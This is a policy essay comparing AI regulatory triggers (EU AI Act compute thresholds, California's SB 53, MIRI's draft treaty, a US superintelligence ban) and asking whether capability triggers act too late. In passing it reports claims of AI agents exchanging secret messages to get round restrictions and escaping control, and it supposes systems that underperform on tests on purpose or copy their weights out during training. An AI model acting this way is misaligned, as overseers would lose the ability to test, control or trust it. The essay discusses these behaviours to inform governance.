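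Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data and compute, benchmark results, level of autonomy, "the tools it has access to" and number of users.

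Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission after they meet the condition or learn that they will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission says developers should estimate their total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. The duty to notify can therefore arise before there is a model to test.

The guidelines also count computation used outside pre-training. Suppose a developer plans 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training, 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate artificial training text and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> of reinforcement learning. None of these reaches the threshold alone, but together they make 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer must notify. Later training by the same developer, before or after release, is treated as part of the same model.

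Under the guidelines, an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning used less than 1/300 of that amount. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 would easily exceed it if Cursor's own figures are right. A modifier who cannot find out the original training compute of a systemic-risk model instead uses a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

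Above the compute threshold, the burden of proof is on the provider, which may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify a designation using the Annex XIII criteria. A developer of a model at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP can therefore stay outside the systemic-risk rules without proving anything about the model's capabilities, unless somebody brings evidence to the Commission.

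### California's count and a draft treaty's second limit

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the model has any abilities.

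If the counting rule is read literally, a start-up that does a trivial amount of fine-tuning on another company's 10<sup>26</sup> model seems to produce a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. The EU's one-third rule avoids this odd result.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that sets out their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to explain how they decide when a changed model needs a new disclosure. The state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state would have to prove that the company broke a reporting duty or its own published rules, but not that the model was dangerous.

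The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets much lower limits because it aims to stop frontier development. States would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, without anyone having to show that a particular run was dangerous.

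The second limit catches projects that the first would miss. For example, a developer might spend 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on pre-training and want to add 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> of reinforcement learning. The total of 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> is below the first limit, but the reinforcement learning alone is twice the second. The second limit also applies to models that existed before the treaty, so a company could not put a powerful open-weight model through a large new round of training. The limit would still allow fine-tuning like Toolformer's, which took about a ten-thousandth of the permitted amount.

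The table compares the triggers. The rows for the two bans describe the definitions that their sponsors and the press have published.

| Text | What it measures | When it can act | Whether later enhancements count | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban: superintelligence | Ability compared with humans, or ability to disempower humanity | During or after training; earlier only against attempts | Yes; under the 3 September wording, even before anyone makes an "easy" one | Prosecutors: the ability and at least recklessness |
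| US ban: precursors | Any one of six traits | During or after training | Yes, once a system shows the trait | Prosecutors: the trait and at least recklessness |
| US ban: pause | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Before training | Scaffolds and heavier use do not | Government: the compute; later, companies must win approval |
| UK bill | Ability to neutralise human authorities | No stage specified in the definition | Not addressed in the definition | Prosecutors: the ability |
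| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or the Commission's assessment | Before training; designation at any time | The provider's training does; an outsider's above one third; scaffolds only through designation | Provider above the line, Commission below it |
| SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | When training starts | Further training does; scaffolds do not | State: a broken duty |
| MIRI draft | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total, 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training | Before training | Large post-training does; scaffolds do not | Nobody has to prove danger |

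### Two identical copies, one with a strong scaffold

Suppose two companies hold identical copies of a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One uses it to answer customers' questions in a plain chat window. The other runs it in a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, where it can break into well-protected computers.

The compute rules treat the copies alike because their weights have the same training history. Both are below the thresholds in California, the EU and the American pause, even though the second copy performs like a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The MIRI draft would have prohibited the original training run, which was twice the permitted size, so neither copy would exist.

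In the EU, the Commission could still designate the model. Annex XIII mentions tools, which would help the Commission argue that the scaffolded result counts. But the designation would apply to the model, so the duties would fall on its original provider. The company that built the dangerous scaffold did no training, so under the guidelines it would not become the model's provider. It might have other duties under the Act's rules for AI systems, depending on how people used the product.

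The American ban on precursors applies to systems. The scaffolded copy is plainly a system that can hack into computers, so the company running it would be in breach. The chat copy is harder to classify. If "system" means the weights together with the software around them, that copy is lawful. If a court looked at the "capacity" of the weights, as Harding and Sharadin's account of practitioners would suggest, both copies have the capacity to hack, because on that account a model need only succeed reliably under one set of conditions. The 3 September wording on easy modification supports the second reading, at least where the scaffold is easy to copy.

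On that reading, the recklessness requirement would protect the first company only for a while, because the company could not easily claim to be unaware of the risk once the second company's results became public. The British definition raises the same problem, since it depends on what a system "can" do without stating under what conditions.

### A new scaffold for an old model

A developer could lawfully release a model in 2023, and in 2026 a customer could, without the developer's involvement, write a scaffold that takes the model past a capability threshold.

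The customer's scaffold does not trigger SB 53, because the customer hasn't trained anything and the developer hasn't released a new or substantially modified model. The developer's own framework might commit it to test again, but the law leaves that largely to the developer. The limits in MIRI's draft treaty do not apply either, although the treaty also restricts some kinds of AI research, and a state might argue that designing the scaffold was one of them.

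The EU's scientists could alert the Commission, which could then designate the old model. However, high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. By 2026, an improved 2023 model may have reached a level that would have caused alarm when it came out and still be well behind the frontier. The presumption avoids this problem because it depends on a fixed number of FLOP, but it does not account for the new scaffold. Annex XIII gives the Commission discretion but does not specify which of these considerations should take priority.

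The American ban would apply to the customer, who has developed and now possesses a forbidden system. Whether it would apply to anyone else depends on how courts read "system" and whether "easily modified" is in the law. On the broad reading, the developer and everyone else who holds the weights would also possess something unlawful once the scaffold became easy to copy. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. It could order a company to delete a closed model, but it would have to find every copy of an open-weight model.

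If the customer had fine-tuned the model, the answers would change. In the EU, the customer would become a provider after using a third of the original model's training compute. Under the MIRI draft, the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply regardless of the original model's size. In California, a customer who started from a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model could become a frontier developer almost at once. Two customers who obtained the same dangerous result, one with a scaffold and one with training, would therefore have different legal duties under all three sets of rules.

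Under S. 2938, the outcome would depend on whether the customer was deploying a new system or using one that had already been tested. If the customer was only using a tested system, the government would have tested the model with 2023 methods and would have no new occasion to test it when it mattered.

### A capability that appears only at a large budget

None of the capability definitions in the table includes a token budget or a success rate, so it is unclear how they apply to cases like AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Under the American ban, a prosecutor could reasonably argue that the system has the trait because it succeeded once in a run with a large token budget. The defence could also reasonably answer that a 5% success rate at an ordinary budget is not a capacity to do anything reliably.

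The law's wording about easy modification may not apply when a user buys more tokens, because that doesn't modify the model in the ordinary sense, and the model could do the task all along. A court might reasonably find that a system "exhibits" an ability whenever somebody pays enough to get it, in which case the law would cover weak models that succeed once in ten thousand tries. The new department could settle this by writing budgets into its rules, but it would first have to decide whether to use an ordinary customer's budget or a hostile government's.

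Compute thresholds avoid the dispute because they ignore use, and Ord objects to them for that reason. The EU guidelines count the compute for running a model only when the run produces material for further training. Annex XIII mentions "scalability", but the Commission would have to stretch the word to cover a user's token budget. SB 53 has no comparable criterion.

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to an answer, by controlling hardware. States would have to put clusters of more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in monitored facilities. Heavy inference needs many chips or a long time, so much of it would happen where inspectors could see it. But the draft doesn't limit this inference, and inspectors would mainly be looking for forbidden training.

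### Whether the American ban is too broad

Schlangen's main objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is that it would outlaw AI already in use. His best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who claimed in their press release introducing it that current models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, any one of which makes a system illegal. Schlangen grants that people could argue about whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

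He is probably right about the text. A lawyer for Anthropic could reply that its models mostly assist researchers and so don't automate the process. The dispute would then be over whether the models "greatly accelerate" it, and both sides could cite METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The hacking trait is harder to dispute, since Astra found and exploited flaws that nobody had reported. The ability to deceive humans, as Roll Call paraphrases that trait, would fit any chatbot that can write a convincing false email.

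The sponsors reply that they mean to cover some of these abilities now. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of humans. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives as reasons that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, and that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. The announcement also quotes the three companies' promises to stop or pause development if it became unsafe, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. That charge is too sweeping for OpenAI,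 which had delayed some training of Astra's successors in August.

The sponsors and the critic therefore largely agree about what the list covers. They disagree about whether it should be legal to have such systems, and whether a criminal law is the right way to stop them. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, which is a fair description of the pause because it applies only from 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But the ban on precursors, as Schlangen describes it, has no minimum size and would cover a small model that someone had specialised for hacking.

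Broad triggers are useful when capabilities are discovered late. Hacking and research skills appear well before superintelligence, so a ban triggered by them can take effect early enough to allow for testers' mistakes. This provides the safety margin in the earlier formula without anyone having to calculate it. But if today's models have these skills, the margin is already used up. A higher threshold, such as covering only systems that double the pace of AI research, would exempt more of today's models, but it would require the kind of measurement that METR could make only roughly after nearly three months inside one company.

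The sponsors' plan to remove dangerous capabilities instead of destroying every offending model would soften the effect on existing products, but the department would then have to certify that an ability was gone. In the password experiments, a few good demonstrations often restored skills that a model no longer showed, so a model's failure on a test after removal would be weak evidence that it had lost the ability.

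Some who want stronger rules also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. The day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" covering only RSI for the new Congress and said he thought some Republicans might support it.

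When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would have to define the term, including how much of the research an AI system must do, and with how much human direction, before the law treats the system as building its successor.

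## Whether a capability trigger comes too late

However Congress defined recursive self-improvement, somebody would still have to notice that a system was capable of it. The same is true of any ban whose trigger is a capability, and critics of such bans can argue that the noticing will come too late. Let L be the level of capability that the ban forbids. The argument has four premises:

1. The ban binds only when somebody recognises that a system has reached L.
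2. Nobody can recognise this without testing a system that a developer has already trained.
3. Tests understate what a system can do, and the rest of its ability comes to light later.
4. In the interval, the system can cause, or help people to cause, the harm that legislators wanted to prevent.

Therefore, the ban acts too late.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and tests it in February, when it scores below L. In October an outside engineer builds a scaffold that raises its score above L, and in December a regulator confirms the result. The weights have not changed since January, so the ban takes effect 11 months after the model could first have done the harm. A perfect test in February would have cut the delay to one month. Whether either delay matters depends on what people, or the model itself, can do in the meantime.

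### Who holds which premises

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue for the third premise, which they call the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development or after release, and the range of possible tasks is too large to test in full. They cite a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company has to give a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. They also hold a version of the fourth premise, because models spread quickly once they exist. But they don't conclude that capability triggers fail, and instead want regulation at every stage, with a risk assessment before training, outside testing before release and another assessment whenever somebody finds a significant new ability.

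*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists unnoticed abilities among the limits of testing and adds that a model may later use other models as tools, including ones nobody has built yet. Even a flawless test at release could not cover abilities that depend on models not yet built.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) come closest to making the whole argument. Barnett and Thiergart write that tests can show the latest point at which somebody must act, but that nobody should count on a test to provide a warning before a catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why governments shouldn't wait and pause later. The field has no reliable way to predict when systems will become dangerous, so these researchers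 want governments to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous one. Once a system can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance.

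Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence commit themselves to only part of this argument. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It contains no claim about testing. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, interprets it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. Such a ban would apply before anyone recognised a finished system as superintelligent.

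Some people who want a pause in AI development argue that if today's models have a lot of unused ability, a model that crosses a red line in a test may already be far beyond it.

### Naming potential or precursors

As stated, the premise about recognition is mistaken, because a law can apply before officials can enforce it. A ban on possessing a system with ability L applies from the day the system has that ability, whether or not anyone knows. A developer who expects outsiders to find the ability later has a reason to keep its systems well below L now.

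The threat of punishment only works on developers who can tell how close they are to L and who expect to be punished. The American bill's recklessness standard would spare developers whose honest tests missed the ability. Courts also can't undo an irreversible disaster.

A law can also apply to systems that might have or gain dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general models that "could" have such abilities, because many safeguards have to start before anyone knows whether a model has those abilities. The sponsors' phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" has the same purpose. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

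The best reply is that somebody has to recognise potential too, and potential is harder to prove than ability. A prosecutor would have to show that a model could reach L by predicting the effect of enhancements that nobody has tried. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of such models is too imprecise for a statute, and suggest using very large training compute as an initial way to pick them out. A law that relied on compute to identify potential would in practice regulate models by their training compute.

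It is easier to prosecute on the basis of precursors because testers can observe them. But Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways precursors can fail to give a warning. One is that models may get from the precursor to the danger too quickly for the testing schedule. Going from a time horizon of 28 hours to one of 160 takes about two and a half doublings, which is ten months if horizons double every four months and five months if they double every two. A regulator who tested every six months would have time to act in the slower case but might have none in the faster one.

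Both abilities may also arrive together because they have the same cause. For example, a scaffold with better memory might let a model plan a long attack and carry it out, when it could do neither before.

Barnett and Thiergart give no real case in which a dangerous skill appeared without a lesser one coming first. In cyberattacks, the lesser skill came first. Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them, and Mythos Preview could do both. But the public had only weeks of warning, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month that its staff began using Mythos Preview. Naming precursors in a trigger therefore weakens the premise about recognition, but how much it helps depends on how early the chosen precursor appears.

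### Warnings before training ends

Regulators don't have to wait for a finished system to recognize a capability if they can forecast it or test checkpoints during training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation was easier while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Regulators could see who was buying chips and electricity, and scaling laws roughly predicted how large an advance a training run would produce. That advantage shrinks as more of the improvement comes from other methods.

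MIRI's draft treaty has a capability trigger that works during training. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP are legal, but the developer must report the code, the data and the expected compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can then demand checkpoints and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. So although the treaty's ban is based on compute, it uses a capability test as a second safeguard.

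Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that the law can rely much on such tests. They argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may be "fundamentally indeterminate" until training is complete, and perhaps afterwards. If an ability depends on later post-training and on the software around the model, there may be no settled fact about it to discover halfway through pre-training. Forecasting has also been unreliable, with forecasters repeatedly underestimating scores in mathematics and programming.

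Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. If each model is only slightly stronger than a well-studied predecessor, that predecessor is a good guide to what the new model can do. But a developer can follow this rule only if it can predict the size of the jump, and the rule doesn't limit enhancements made after training.

The value of a partial warning depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must prove that a system has reached L, evidence that a run might reach it is not enough, and prosecutors have to wait for a finished system. If the developer must instead show that the run will stay below L, the same uncertainty is enough to stop the run. OpenAI's first, inconclusive finding about Astra would have been enough to trigger a ban that puts the burden on the developer.

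The premise that a capability can be recognized only in a trained system is therefore roughly true of a ban that prosecutors enforce in the usual way, but false of one that requires developers to prove before training that a model will stay below L. Tests give only lower bounds on ability, so no developer can strictly prove this, and a regulator who required strict proof would refuse nearly every large training run.

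### Bounding what the tests miss

Most people agree that tests understate what AI models can do, but they disagree about how much, and about whether a law can allow for it. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety margin, which they call a "safety buffer". It works if testers can put an upper limit on how much later work will add to a model's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish upper limits on what a model can do, but they concede that for misuse by people, testers only have to find more than attackers can, rather than everything. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or the means to fine-tune it. They lose most of their advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can match a hostile state, because public information gives little idea of what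 such a state can do.

One good objection to a fixed buffer is that the same post-training method can improve one skill enormously and others not at all. Davidson and colleagues estimate that instruction training, which used about 0.3% of the original compute, improved GPT-3's ability to follow instructions more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have. It added nothing on many other language tests. A buffer wide enough to cover the gain in following instructions would forbid practically every model, and a tester can't know beforehand which skills will improve that much.

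A system that pursues its own goals also poses a different problem from a human attacker. It might use abilities that no tester had found, or do badly on purpose when it recognised a test. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can't expose a type of attack that no human has thought of.

Companies that rely on buffers haven't explained them well. Stelling and colleagues scored one developer's rules 25% on how well they describe its allowance for post-training enhancements. The developer said it might test more often or lower its alert level if progress outran its buffer, but it didn't explain which enhancements it had assumed or how it had forecast them. Stelling and colleagues add that the problem is greater with reasoning models, because extra inference-time compute can add to their capabilities.

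A buffer is defensible for a closed model, a well-studied skill such as programming, and a human attacker of limited means, because testers then have some evidence about the size of the gap. For models with public weights, poorly tested fields, and systems that might act against their testers, any figure would be a guess.

### What can happen in the interval

Some dangerous abilities may appear only after large-scale reinforcement learning or very heavy inference. Few people have the resources for either, so few could reach such an ability before the trigger takes effect, and governments know who most of those people are.

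Other enhancements are cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning it would cost less than $500,000 at their typical figure of under 1% of the original compute, and less than $5,000 at their lowest figure of under 0.01%. These amounts exclude staff costs. Running the enhanced model for a single user costs far less than training it.

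A late trigger can still be useful, because officials could order the developer to withdraw the model, secure its weights and stop training a larger one. Suppose a model in public use has a 1% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. A ban that removed the model after 11 months would reduce that chance to about 10%.

That calculation assumes that officials can remove the model and that the risk is spread evenly over time. Anderljung and colleagues give reasons to doubt the first assumption. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A team at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Competitors also catch up. DeepMind seems to have had a model that outperformed GPT-3 on many tests about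 seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. By the time the regulator in the January example acted, many people could have had copies of the model or equivalents.

The assumption about timing is weakest for the dangers that motivate a ban on superintelligence. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a powerful system with harmful goals could do damage while its developer was still training it or using it internally, for example by copying its weights to an outside server. Such an escape would probably happen early if it happened at all, so removing the model after 11 months might achieve nothing.

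Scher and colleagues warn that AI that automates AI research could find more efficient training methods, which would let developers get around hardware limits. Developers would still have those methods after deleting the system. The argument that a capability trigger comes too late is therefore strong for self-improving systems and open-weight models, but much weaker for a closed model whose main danger is misuse by customers.

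### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The weak conclusion is that a ban with its trigger set at the danger level itself will fail unless the regulator is lucky, and a ban on an irreversible harm shouldn't depend on luck. This conclusion assumes only that enforcement waits until someone recognizes the capability, that this normally happens after training, that tests miss at least a little of a system's true ability, and that the delay is long enough for serious harm. If a system could escape or sabotage its developer during training, the conclusion would hold even with perfect tests.

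The strong conclusion is that no capability trigger can work, wherever the law sets it, so a single trigger that acted in time would refute it. The conclusion follows only if the premises also hold at every lower level. No precursor can reliably appear in time, forecasts and checkpoints can give no useful warning, no safety margin can be wide enough to cover what tests miss, and there must be serious danger even in the interval after a low trigger.

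A legislature could make a capability trigger act in time by setting it low enough to stop every useful model. The claim worth debating is therefore that no capability trigger acts in time without unacceptable drawbacks.

Few of the people who supply the premises accept the strong conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines and a commitment to halt development when a test shows that a system has crossed one, though they say tests should not be the only basis for precautions. Scher and colleagues come closer, since they refuse to make capability the main trigger, but their treaty still uses it to pause monitored runs. The evidence supports the weak conclusion well, but it supports the strong one only where nobody can put an upper bound on the later gains, as with public weights, or where the system may hide its ability.

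### The cost of acting early

A lower trigger misses fewer dangerous systems but stops more harmless ones. Suppose 100 models have measured time horizons of 10 hours (50 models), 30 hours (30 models), 60 hours (10 models) and 160 hours (10 models). Later work multiplies the horizon by 2 for 50% of the models in each group, by 6 for 40%, and by 20 for 10%. If models become dangerous at 160 hours, 35 of the 100 eventually do.

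| Trigger level | Models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 10 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 65 |
| 28 hours | 50 | 5 of 35 | 20 of 65 |

Lowering the trigger from 160 hours to 28 catches 20 more dangerous models but also stops 20 more harmless ones. The remaining five dangerous models all scored only 10 hours. A trigger low enough to catch them would stop all 100 models, including another 45 harmless ones, or nine for each additional dangerous model caught. If dangerous models were rarer than in this example, more harmless models would be stopped for each dangerous one caught.

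Whether stopping harmless models is acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous one could do. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and someone who thinks a missed model could cause extinction would readily stop nine harmless ones to prevent it. Someone who mainly fears expensive cyberattacks would probably not stop that many.

An early trigger can ban training at a scale developers have already reached, as MIRI's own limit would. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, and estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had used more. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale without an exemption, which the draft mentions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of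 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

Dean Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence on similar grounds, saying in an exchange thezvi quotes that he doesn't understand how existing research could proceed in practice under a ban that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe. thezvi replies that the Statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so a reasonable ban would hardly affect current work. This reply holds only if officials can tell which projects have a substantial chance of producing superintelligence, which will be difficult if abilities are discovered late.

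Using two trigger levels can reduce the number of harmless models that are stopped. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that a project must report and those that would pause development or deployment. In the example, a model that reached 28 hours might have to be reported, secured against theft and tested more often, but it would be stopped only if it scored higher. The 20 harmless models would then stay in use under these extra requirements. However, a model that recorded 30 hours and later reached 600 would also stay in use unless the repeated tests detected the increase. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that after a worrying test result, companies will be under pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the result is weak evidence.

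### Triggers that skip the capability test

A compute limit works without anyone having to recognise an ability, as long as models below the limit stay harmless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years would match one that needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, so they also want to restrict research on better training methods. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting, so the limit has to be low enough to allow for the gains from those techniques.

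*The Closing Window* (2026) adds a second condition, that dangerous models must still need large clusters of chips that inspectors can watch. Developers might learn to spread one training run over many small, legal clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks. So a compute limit can still come too late if governments lower it more slowly than training methods improve.

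Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of the case against capability triggers but draw a different conclusion. They add that a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. They also reject compute as a substitute. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have been below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in an earlier California bill. A limit that is too high today will also cover too many models later, as compute gets cheaper, and regulators would have less attention to give each one.

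They propose to regulate companies instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a safe product can become risky overnight because of something else the bank does. If a covered company's old model turned out to have a dangerous ability, the company would already be subject to duties such as testing and reporting, and nobody would first have to show that the model qualified.

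A spending trigger answers the premises about recognition and testing for the largest developers, but only for rules they can follow while continuing to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify the duties or propose a ban. A ban triggered by spending alone would close the largest AI companies whether or not they were close to superintelligence, so a legislature that wanted to forbid only superintelligence would still need to define it. The spending trigger also wouldn't cover the outsider in the January example, because an engineer can build a scaffold around an open-weight model for far less than $1 billion.
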